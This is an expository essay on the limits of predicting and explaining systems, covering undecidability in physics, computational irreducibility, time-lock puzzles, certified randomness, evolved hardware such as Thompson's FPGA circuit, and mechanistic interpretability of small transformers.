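Gu and colleagues go further and suggest that some models, such as the three-dimensional Ising model, may have no known exact solution because none exists. That is possible, but lacking an exact formula is a much weaker property than being undecidable. Physicists have calculated the main properties of the standard three-dimensional Ising model numerically to several digits without an exact solution.

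Later work is somewhat less contrived. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza et al., 2024) reviews dozens of such results, most from the past 15 years. The best known is from 2015 and concerns the spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a quantum material out of its ground state. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf described a flat material in which the forces between neighbouring particles are the same everywhere. According to Quanta Magazine, the material has a gap if the program built into it halts, and no gap if the program runs for ever.

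### Which variables will matter later

Landgrebe and Smith hold that a machine engineers can model differs from a complex system in having a fixed list of variables. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) describes a system that has such a list, but there is no general method for determining which of those variables will ever matter.

The paper starts from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's argument that evolution keeps producing new functions that nobody could have listed beforehand. Palessandro calls a system "formally pre-statable" if we can list in advance every variable that a description of it might need, and "dynamically pre-statable" if we can also tell, for each variable on the list, whether the description will ever need it.

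The example is a small machine with a display that shows one binary digit and an endless row of hidden digits, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which never change. At each step, a controller either copies one hidden digit to the display or sets the display to 0. The task is to predict the display over the next few steps. If the controller is about to copy digit 2, then 5, then 2 again, a forecaster needs to know only the present display and hidden digits 2 and 5. The variables that might matter are easy to list, since they are just the display and the numbered digits.

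Whether the forecaster can tell which digits will matter depends on the controller. If it copies the digits in order, anyone can state in advance when each one will become relevant. Suppose instead that it runs all possible programs in rotation, one step of each at a time, so that none is delayed for ever. Program number *n* takes the number *n* as its input, and if it halts, the controller copies digit *n* once. Digit *n* then matters at some point if and only if program *n* halts, so no procedure can decide, for every digit, whether it will ever matter. Anyone who runs the machine for long enough will see a digit become relevant if it ever does, but no length of run can show that a digit will stay irrelevant.

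An engineer might face this problem when deciding which measurements to keep. The problem is limited, though, because anyone can run the controller a thousand steps ahead and list the digits needed in that time. The only undecidable question is whether a digit will *ever* matter. The result is not evidence that evolution behaves this way, because Palessandro gave the controller the halting problem to work on.

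Palessandro also proves that no list of finitely described variables can generate every mathematically possible way of grouping the states of an infinite system, because there are far more groupings than finite descriptions. Palessandro says the result is less important because most of the groupings have no physical meaning.

### Infinite systems and single cases

All these constructions contain something infinite, such as a position with infinitely many digits or an unlimited memory. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues say that every undecidable problem must involve an infinity, and they regard undecidability as a feature of a mathematical model, not of the physical thing it describes. Palessandro proves that neither difficulty arises in a deterministic system with finitely many states. Such a system eventually repeats itself, so one can list every variable that matters by following it until the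 first repetition and noting which ones mattered.

Physicists disagree about how much this weakens the results. Quanta Magazine quotes David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, as saying they are very profound but have no implications for humans. Moore thinks it is "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Gu and colleagues, among others, reply that science needs infinite models, such as the continuous fluid in simulations of the ocean.

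If the magnet is finite and the field along its top edge fixes the starting pattern, a person who knows the design can find the ground state by running the automaton one layer at a time. The work grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. The problem is much harder if the top row is free and we ask whether *any* starting pattern makes a certain output spin 1. This is the same as asking whether some setting of the switches lights a warning lamp. Gu and Perales use this problem to show that finding the lowest energy of a finite lattice is NP-complete, which the mathematician Francisco Barahona had proved in another way in 1982. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Finding the lowest energy of a finite lattice is therefore decidable, but it may be intractable for large lattices.

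A real magnet also has a temperature. *Making Classical Ground State Spin Computing Fault-Tolerant* (2010) points out that a wire of *n* spins reliably carries its value to the far end only if the thermal energy is below about 1/*n* of the energy that one error adds. A wire a thousand times as long must therefore be kept at a thousandth of the temperature. Without some form of error correction, a large lattice of this kind would be full of errors. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues say it is an open question which undecidability results still hold under realistic noise.

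A related effect does occur in finite systems. In 2018 Johannes Bausch and colleagues designed quantum materials that behave one way at every size up to a finite threshold and differently above it. The designer can make the threshold as large as desired, so tests on small samples would not reveal how a large one behaves. These materials are artificial, and nobody has found one like them in nature, but they show that a system can work at a hundred sizes and fail at the next.

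Another objection is that undecidability concerns whole classes of systems, so physicists may well be able to calculate the spectral gap of a particular material, such as copper. Quanta Magazine quotes Naoto Shiraishi, who proved a similar result about the spread of heat, as saying, "If you think too generally, you will fail."

This is right about most systems but, as with programs, some individual cases cannot be settled from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (Tachikawa, 2022) gives an example from physics. It uses a program that goes through all the consequences of the axioms and stops if it reaches a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs for ever. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that consistent axioms of this strength cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the program never stops.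 In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson wrote out a machine of this kind with only 7,910 internal states. Tachikawa builds such a program into a theory of particles, which then has a property that the standard axioms cannot settle.

An engineer could still predict what that machine will do. Almost every mathematician expects the axioms to be consistent, so it will probably keep running. One particular set of axioms cannot prove this, but stronger axioms can. Tachikawa adds that undecidable questions are easier to find in a broader class of systems. Classical mechanics as a whole contains them, because people can build computers within it. Undecidable questions are also easier to find in broader classes of programs, which is why restricting the form of programs helps engineers work out what they will do.

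### Behaviour with no shortcut

Running a finite deterministic system always shows what it will do after a given number of steps. In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau based a definition of emergence on whether there is a quicker way to find out. Bedau calls a large-scale property *weakly emergent* if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be derived only by simulation. (Chalmers uses the same term more loosely.) One of Bedau's examples is the R-pentomino, a five-cell pattern in the Game of Life. People found by running it that it changes irregularly for 1,103 generations before it settles into simple shapes and a few departing gliders.

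The physicist Stephen Wolfram had introduced a similar idea in the 1980s. A system is *computationally irreducible* if working out its state after *n* steps takes about as much computation as running it for *n* steps. Wolfram expected this to be common even among systems with very simple rules.

Rule 90 and Rule 110 are automata that each consist of a single row of cells. In Rule 90, a cell is alive at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is alive now. After 1,024 steps, or any other power of two, a cell is alive if exactly one of the cells that many places to its left and right was alive at the start, so its state can be worked out without running the steps in between. In Rule 110, a cell is alive at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is alive now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all alive. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for this rule, and Matthew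 Cook has proved that it can carry out any computation.

How a system's output looks is a poor guide to whether the system has a shortcut. Rule 90 has one, but from a random starting row it also looks like noise. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) discusses whether irreducibility means that no shortcut exists or only that nobody knows one. For most of the usual examples, the evidence supports only the second, weaker claim.

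Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye have made the best attempt at a precise definition. Wolfram's description rules out too little or too much, depending on how literally we take it. A program that goes through slightly altered versions of every step has not found a shortcut, even though it never visits the system's actual states. Let *f*(*n*) be the state after *n* steps. In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) calls *f* irreducible if every program that computes *f*(*n*) must pass through results close to *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(*n*). "Close" means that a further program can convert each of these results into the true one in no more time than an average step takes, up to a constant factor. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) proved that if a system is irreducible, no computation of its *n*th state can be faster than the simulation.

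But nobody has proved that any system meets the definition. Zwirn lists several candidates, including Rule 110, and says that proving it for them is currently out of reach. Another candidate is Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white squares. It turns left on white and right on black, changes the colour of the square and moves one square forward. After about 10,000 irregular steps from a white grid, it begins to repeat a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away in a straight line. The simulation itself proves this result, because once the cycle has begun and the ant has only white squares ahead of it, the cycle must continue. Zwirn therefore overstates the difficulty in writing that no one can prove it. Nobody knows, however, whether the ant ends up in this cycle from every grid with finitely many black squares.

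Computer scientists have proved a weaker result about programs in general, which is that no method can predict every program's output much faster than running the program. This follows from an argument like Turing's, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used in 1965 to show that computers can solve more problems when given more time. Suppose that a predictor could take any program and any number *t*, and report after √*t* steps what the program will have printed by step *t*. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and prints something different from the prediction. It would finish well before step *t*, so the predictor would be wrong. The same limit applies to systems that can run any program efficiently, such as the Game of Life.

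It does not rule out shortcuts for particular starting patterns, though, and many patterns have them. In 1984 the programmer Bill Gosper published a method for the Game of Life that stores the result for each block of cells and reuses it when the same block appears again. On regular patterns it can jump ahead by trillions of generations. Shortcuts can also exist for just a summary of the behaviour. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some automata whose detailed behaviour seems to be irreducible are simple and predictable at a coarser scale, which may be all an engineer needs.

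### Puzzles that take a fixed number of steps

Cryptographers deliberately design systems whose behaviour has no shortcut. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the *time-lock puzzle*, a way to encrypt a message so that its recipients can't read it until later. Anyone can work out the key, but only through a long calculation whose steps must be done in order. A thousand computers are no faster than one, because no step can begin until the previous one is finished.

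The calculation is repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number, squares it, keeps only the remainder on division by a fixed number *N*, and squares again. For example, start with 2 and square it ten times with *N* = 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. (The results repeat because 77 is so small. With an *N* of several hundred digits, a well-chosen puzzle does not repeat within any practical time.)

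Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find the answer without the ten squarings. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰, which is 1,024. A theorem of Leonhard Euler's implies that powers of 2 divided by 77 leave the same remainder whenever their exponents differ by a multiple of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Since 1,024 leaves remainder 4 on division by 60, the answer is 2⁴ = 16. The sender of a real puzzle chooses two large primes, keeps them secret like the key to a cipher, and multiplies them to get *N*. The sender can then use the same shortcut to prepare in a fraction of a second a puzzle that takes everyone else years to solve.

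In 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle, LCS35, to mark the 35th anniversary of a computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings with an *N* of 616 digits. The designer of such a puzzle can fix the number of steps but has to guess how long each will take. Rivest expected the whole computation to take about 35 years, allowing for faster computers. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after running an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years. A team using a specially programmed chip was about to finish after only two months. Both carried out every squaring, but each one took less time than Rivest had assumed.

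Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the factors of *N*. Anyone who could factor *N* would have one, and a large enough quantum computer could do that. Lior Rotem and Gil Segev showed in 2020 that any large shortcut using only ordinary arithmetic on remainders would also provide a way to factor *N*, which is some evidence against an easier one. A shortcut that uses the digits of the numbers in some other way remains possible.

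Anyone who doubts the answer to a time-lock puzzle has to repeat the whole calculation or trust the sender, which is a drawback for public use. In 2018 Dan Boneh, Joseph Bonneau, Benedikt Bünz and Ben Fisch defined the *verifiable delay function* to solve this problem. Computing its output takes a set number of successive steps, but anyone can check the output quickly. In a public lottery, for example, the organisers can put everyone's contributions through a delay function so that the last person to contribute cannot calculate the effect of different choices in time to pick a favourable one.

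Benjamin Wesolowski found a simple way to check the result of repeated squaring. Suppose someone claims that squaring 2 ten times, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴, leaves remainder 16 on division by 77. The checker picks a random prime number, say 7. The claimant divides the exponent 1,024 by 7, which gives 146 with remainder 2, and supplies the remainder of 2¹⁴⁶ on division by 77, which is 53. The checker then calculates 53⁷ × 2², keeps the remainder on division by 77, and finds 16. This works because 146 × 7 + 2 = 1,024. In practice the checker picks from an enormous set of primes, so a person with a false answer has almost no chance of passing. For 80 trillion squarings, the check still takes only a few hundred multiplications, although nobody could have predicted the answer faster than by doing the squarings. Nobody may know the factors of the divisor *N* (77 in this example), so whoever creates *N*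 must destroy them, or the designers must use a different kind of arithmetic.

Some other delay functions have turned out to have shortcuts. MinRoot, which the Ethereum Foundation considered for its blockchain, repeatedly takes fifth roots of remainders on division by a prime number. Checking a fifth root takes three multiplications, but finding one takes about 250 in a row by the usual method. In 2024 Alex Biryukov and colleagues showed that many processors working in parallel can find a root sooner. The root of a product is the product of the roots, so an attacker can prepare a table of the roots of small numbers. The processors then search for a way to write the number as a product of small numbers, and the attacker multiplies their roots from the table. The attack needs a great deal of hardware, but delay functions are meant to slow down attackers who have that much.

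### Random numbers that come with a guarantee

Anyone who does the required computation can learn a delay function's output, but no amount of computation would reveal a quantum random number generator's output in advance, because that output is undetermined. Buyers cannot use statistical tests to confirm that a generator is genuine, since a dishonest maker could fill the device with digits from a stored list that would pass every test.

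Physicists can rule this out with a game. Two devices, too far apart for a signal to pass between them before they answer, each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. They win the round if their answers match, unless both receive 1, in which case their answers must differ. Devices with prepared answers can satisfy at most three of the four possible combinations of questions, so they win at most 75% of rounds on average. Devices that share entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked in a way that classical physics does not allow, can win about 85%. If two devices reliably win more than 75%, their answers cannot all have come from a list, no matter who built them. The argument assumes only that the devices cannot signal to each other and do not know the questions beforehand.

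Perales-Eceiza and colleagues report that no procedure can determine, for every game of this kind, the highest chance of winning that entangled players can achieve, even if we know in advance that they can either win essentially always or at most half the time. Single games can still be solved, and physicists know the exact maximum for the game just described.

In 2025 physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of Colorado Boulder reported on a public service that uses this test with entangled particles of light. In its first 40 days it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, and each success produced 512 random bits. The physicists proved that the bits depart from perfectly even odds by at most about 2⁻⁶⁴, so a user who cannot predict any single bit can still be almost certain that 0 and 1 are equally likely. The proof gives stronger assurance than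 testing the digits could, because it also rules out digits that someone has arranged to look random.

Another 2025 experiment needed only one device. Researchers from the bank JPMorganChase, the quantum computing company Quantinuum and several other institutions sent randomly chosen calculations over the internet to a quantum computer with 56 quantum bits, and required answers within seconds. They used supercomputers to check a sample of the answers, and certified 71,313 bits of randomness. This guarantee depends on the assumption that no ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one in the time allowed. If somebody found a fast enough way to simulate those calculations, a dishonest supplier could pass the check with answers that contain no quantum randomness.

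## Circuits and chips designed by automated search

To design something by search, an engineer needs a way of varying candidate designs and a test that gives each one a score. A program generates some candidates, scores them, varies the best ones, and repeats this until a score is high enough. *Evolutionary algorithms* do so in imitation of natural selection, copying good candidates with small random changes and often combining parts of two candidates. (Neural network training is similar, but it uses calculus to choose each change.)

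Nobody has to know why the winner works, because the program uses only the scores. In *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem*, Sekanina (2005) argues that evolved systems can meet their specification, but we cannot classify them as computing mechanisms because people generally don't understand how or why they compute. On this view, a circuit would become a computing mechanism once somebody worked it out, even though the circuit hadn't changed. It is simpler to say that the circuit has a mechanism and that nobody has explained its behaviour yet.

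### Thompson's tone discriminator

The best-known example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the experiment, which used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit can be changed by loading new settings into its memory. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, each of which could combine signals from its four neighbours using a simple logic function. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner. The settings for these cells took up 1,800 bits, which allows 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², different circuits.

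The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task couldn't be done. A cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

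The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. The program loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. The score was essentially the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. The best circuit passed unchanged into the next generation. The program bred that generation's other 49 circuits from parents it picked with a preference for high scores, and made an average of 2.7 random changes to each.

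Thompson had earlier scored circuits only on whether their output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, and the search failed because small improvements earned nothing. Scoring by the voltage difference gave a small, undeserved score to circuits that merely passed the input through to the output, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson adjusted the formula so that these circuits scored zero.

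The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations the best one was more or less copying its input, and by generation 2,800 the only remaining defect was some rapid flickering at 10 kHz. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the search at generation 5,000. The search took two to three weeks, at five seconds per circuit.

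Thompson writes that some of the outputs during the search "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly, so its output usually goes all the way to 0 or 1. Digital designers follow rules that give each gate time to settle. The search had no such rules, and the gates could also work as analogue components, with voltages between those for 0 and 1.

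Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Only about half of the hundred had any chain of connections leading to the output. A program also held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each one constant if performance did not get worse. This left 32 cells that could not be held constant without harming performance, and several of them had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one of these cells constant badly damaged performance, although the result of its logic function was not sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields.

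### Temperature and the individual chip

During the search, the chip's case stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated it to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures the circuit still mostly distinguished the tones, but its output for one of them was no longer steady.

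Thompson also loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip. The circuit that had performed best lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and another hundred generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, exaggerates the circuit's sensitivity to temperature by stating that it worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory. Thompson's measurements show a more gradual decline in performance, but even a small decline is a problem for a manufacturer selling a million identical chips.

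### What the later analysis explained

In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published a detailed analysis of the circuit. They found that its output changes only when the input falls from high to low, and depends on how long the input has just been high, which is 500 microseconds for the slower tone and 50 for the faster one. Strangely, nearly all the circuit's gates settle into fixed states within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and stay there until it falls. Yet 200 nanoseconds after the fall, the output is correct for the time the input was high.

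To check this, Thompson and Layzell measured the chip's power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also brought internal signals out to a pin and saw no activity, and a circuit for catching very short pulses detected none.

They could explain most of what happens after the pulse. One part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and two other parts turn the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output. The timing of the signals between the parts is critical. The apparently disconnected cells lie on or next to these signals' paths and affect the delays.

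The researchers could not explain how the length of the pulse affects the oscillation. A computer simulation of the circuit never reproduced the behaviour, even when they varied the delays and stray capacitances. A copy built from separate small chips did not reproduce it either. They guessed that some unknown capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell did not know how the circuit measured time, but their analysis gave them a reason to trust its long-term behaviour. Circuits with feedback can work normally for a long time and then suddenly start to behave differently, and a test of a few seconds would not reveal this. Because this circuit returns to the same logic state whenever the input is high, they concluded that such a change was very unlikely.

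### Repeating the experiment on modern chips

Few people could follow up this work because the manufacturer, Xilinx, discontinued the chip, and makers of newer chips kept the format of the chips' settings secret. Hobbyists then worked out the format for a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used the iCE40 to repeat an earlier experiment of Thompson's, in which the circuit has to produce pulses at a chosen frequency.

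Whitley and colleagues first loaded a simple oscillator they had designed by hand into four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, so even a hand-designed circuit without a clock behaved differently on each chip. The evolved oscillator was much more sensitive. On two of three other chips it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the output appeared only after the chip had warmed up for several minutes. Even in normal conditions, the circuit's frequency could be off by as much as 100 Hz. They suggest this may be partly because the test counted pulses for only one second.

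The tone discriminator took longer to reproduce. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes one that researchers evolved on an iCE40, using a set-up that could load over 130 times as many circuits per second as earlier set-ups. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) describes a search that changes only the logic functions of the cells in a clockless circuit with feedback, and takes hours to days on a hobbyist's circuit board. Thompson's result therefore did not depend on one unusual chip, although each evolved circuit may depend on the chip it evolved on.

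### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Search has also produced strange designs for radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones and car radar. At tens of billions of cycles per second, the shape of the metal on a chip strongly affects the signal, so engineers must design the circuit and its electromagnetic fields together. They usually start from standard shapes, such as coils and straight lines, and adjust them. A speaker at IEEE IMS, a microwave engineering conference, argued in 2026 that there is no reason to think this approach gives the best designs.

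At the end of 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published another method in *Nature Communications*. They divide an area of the chip into small squares and use a program to choose which ones to fill with metal. A grid of 25 × 25 squares has 2⁶²⁵, or about 10¹⁸⁸, possible layouts. Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, determine how each layout carries signals, but solving them for every candidate would take too long. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on layouts they had already simulated, to estimate quickly how new ones would behave. An evolutionary algorithm used these estimates to search for layouts that met the engineer's targets. The researchers had several of the designs made, and the designs worked.

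The Princeton group had already designed a power amplifier with the help of deep learning, which it described in *Deep learning based inverse designed millimeter wave passives* (2023). It has since moved on to whole circuits, and *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs* (2025) presents amplifiers for frequencies between 30 and 120 GHz. To design them, the group also used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices lead to high scores.

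Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes an article by Sengupta in which one amplifier "looked more like an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". Boing Boing reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The trade magazine Electronics For You reports more cautiously that the layouts matched the work of experienced engineers and in some cases outperformed it.

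### Calculable behaviour and incomplete models

A designer may be unable to say why a particular square of metal is there, but anyone with the right software can calculate what the whole layout does. Engineers describe such a structure by its *scattering parameters*, which give the size and timing of the wave that leaves each terminal when a wave of a given frequency enters at another. If the wave that leaves is 0.9 times as high as the one that enters, 81% of the power gets through. The metal responds linearly, so its response to a mixture of frequencies is the sum of its responses to each one. Engineers can therefore use a table of scattering parameters across a frequency band to predict the response to any signal in that band, including untested ones. (The transistors in an amplifier are not linear and need separate models.) Known laws and the layout's known shape explain its behaviour,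 but not in a form that a person can read.

Thompson's circuit is different because even a perfect calculation from the usual model of the chip would not predict that the circuit can tell the tones apart. The model is a diagram of logic gates, and it leaves out stray capacitances and the influence of neighbouring cells on each other, which are part of the real mechanism. Thompson notes that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Nobody has managed this, so part of the circuit's behaviour remains unexplained.

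Because of this difference, an engineer can recalculate a radio chip's performance with slightly wider or thinner metal to estimate how much the manufactured copies will vary, but has to try Thompson's circuit on another chip to find out how it will work there. The circuit is still a clear counterexample to the claim that engineers can build only what they can model.

### What the test leaves open

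A search favours whatever raises the score, so the winning design may rely on any condition that happened to stay the same during the tests. Thompson's circuit relied on the temperature of the laboratory and the properties of one piece of silicon. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells an experiment in which Jon Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator. One of their circuits produced the right kind of output, but it was a radio receiver picking up signals from nearby electronic equipment, and it would have been useless away from that equipment. Bird and Layzell admitted, in a paper quoted in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), that even the circuits that did oscillate were hard to explain.

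A design that looks suspicious can still be correct, though. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a set of evolved rules that seemed too small to do its job. The experimenters expected to find a mistake in the scoring, so they tested the rules on every possible case, and all the answers were right. The rules worked because of the order in which the software applied them. There were few enough cases that testing could prove the rules always worked, even before anyone understood how.

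When there are too many cases to check them all, engineers can vary the conditions during the search. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and later built equipment to do this. Researchers at Sussex also evolved robot controllers that worked in several areas of a programmable transistor chip. Thompson acknowledged that the approach might fail, because nobody can test every combination of conditions.

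A fast estimate of the score creates a similar problem. If a neural network overrates some layouts, a search for high scores is likely to find them, so engineers need to check the top-scoring layouts with a full simulation. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a method from the University of Southern California that avoids the estimate by running a full simulation after each change and keeping the change if the result is better.

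Engineers can also test the finished design on something the search never used. In *VPR-Evolve* (2026), AI agents improved the software that arranges circuits on FPGAs, testing their changes on one circuit at a time. The researchers then applied each new version to other circuits. The new versions still did better than the standard software in 17 of the 19 completed trials, but the other two show that an improvement on one circuit may not carry over to others.

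Engineers can instead restrict the search to designs that their model predicts reliably, such as clocked digital circuits. They can then check the winning design against the model, but they miss any better designs that the model doesn't cover. Thompson thought a human designer would have needed much more silicon than his evolved circuit used for the same task. Whitley and colleagues also consider it wasteful to ignore the peculiarities of individual chips, but they acknowledge that most researchers now evolve circuits in simulation, because manufacturers need designs that work on every copy of a chip.

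## How far trained neural networks have been explained

Thompson and Layzell never found out how their evolved circuit measured time, partly because they could not observe what was happening inside the chip. Neural networks are easier to observe. Researchers can record every number a network calculates, change any of them, and run the network again on the same input, but they still have to work out what the numbers do.

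The field that tries to explain how trained neural networks work is called *mechanistic interpretability*. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the work as usually having two stages. Researchers first look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network responsible for some behaviour, and then state the algorithm it carries out. Some researchers instead start with a likely algorithm and look for it in the network.

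Researchers test a circuit by *ablating* the rest of the network (replacing the outputs of the other parts with zeros or averages) and checking whether the behaviour remains. Single neurons are often a poor place to start because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for *features*, patterns of activity across many neurons that each represent one thing, such as a curve in an image.

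### A network that adds by turning a circle

The clearest success is the explanation of a small network that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on this task. Transformers have "attention" steps that move information between positions in the input. Theirs had one layer with 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump *grokking*.

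Nanda and colleagues found the following algorithm in the trained weights:

1. Choose a whole number *k*, called a frequency, and let *w* = 2π*k*/113. Convert the input *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle *wa*. Do the same for *b*.
2. Add the two angles, using cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and the matching formula for the sine. Because 113 steps of size *w* make a whole number of turns, totals of 113 or more end up in the right place.
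3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.
4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would not be enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full cycle of 113. But the same answer scores −0.99 with *k* = 35. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4 and the right answer's is 5.

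Several checks support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply increased the error, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. Replacing the outputs of 433 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas did not change the accuracy.

The algorithm also helped them explain the late jump. They measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training, and found that the circular algorithm developed gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as a training rule that favours small weights removed the memorised answers.

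### How neurons double an angle

Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' outputs contain cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), but not how the neurons calculate it. A neuron adds up weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, so it cannot directly multiply two cosines. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this step for similar networks that add on a clock with 59 hours.

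The attention in their networks was fixed, so it simply averaged the points for *a* and *b*. The midpoint of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, and the neurons have to double this angle. Each neuron has its own offset φ. It takes the positive part of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ), and its output weights multiply this by roughly cos(*wc* + 2φ) for each answer *c*. The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over all the neurons is close to an integral:

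∫ max(0, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) · cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with φ running from −π to π.

In effect, each neuron adds one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, and that area is the score the algorithm needs.

Averaging should give weak scores when *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre and its direction is almost lost. But Yip and colleagues found that the formula without this weakness accounted for 98% of the variation in the scores, against 86% for the formula with it. They traced the difference to a weaker second frequency, twice the main one, in most of the neurons. This second frequency strengthens the right answer for those pairs, and the earlier description of these networks had left it out.

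### Testing an explanation by proving something with it

An explanation can fit well and still be incomplete. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a strict test, in which the explanation is used to prove how accurate the network is. Running the network on every input also proves this without any explanation, but that proof is very long. Understanding the network should make it possible to skip most of the cases. An explanation is better if it gives a shorter proof and if the accuracy it proves is closer to the true figure.

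They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1, and copy whichever number gets the most attention. The table gives average results for three kinds of proof.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence of four numbers | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
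| Check the network's parts separately, on sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95% |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | 2 million | 70% |

The networks are as accurate in the last row as in the first. The proof gets weaker because the weights also contain small irregular values that the explanation does not cover. A short proof cannot examine how these values combine, so it has to assume the worst possible combination. Gross and colleagues call these values structureless errors and expect them to be a serious obstacle in larger networks, because the worst case grows with every part the signal passes through.

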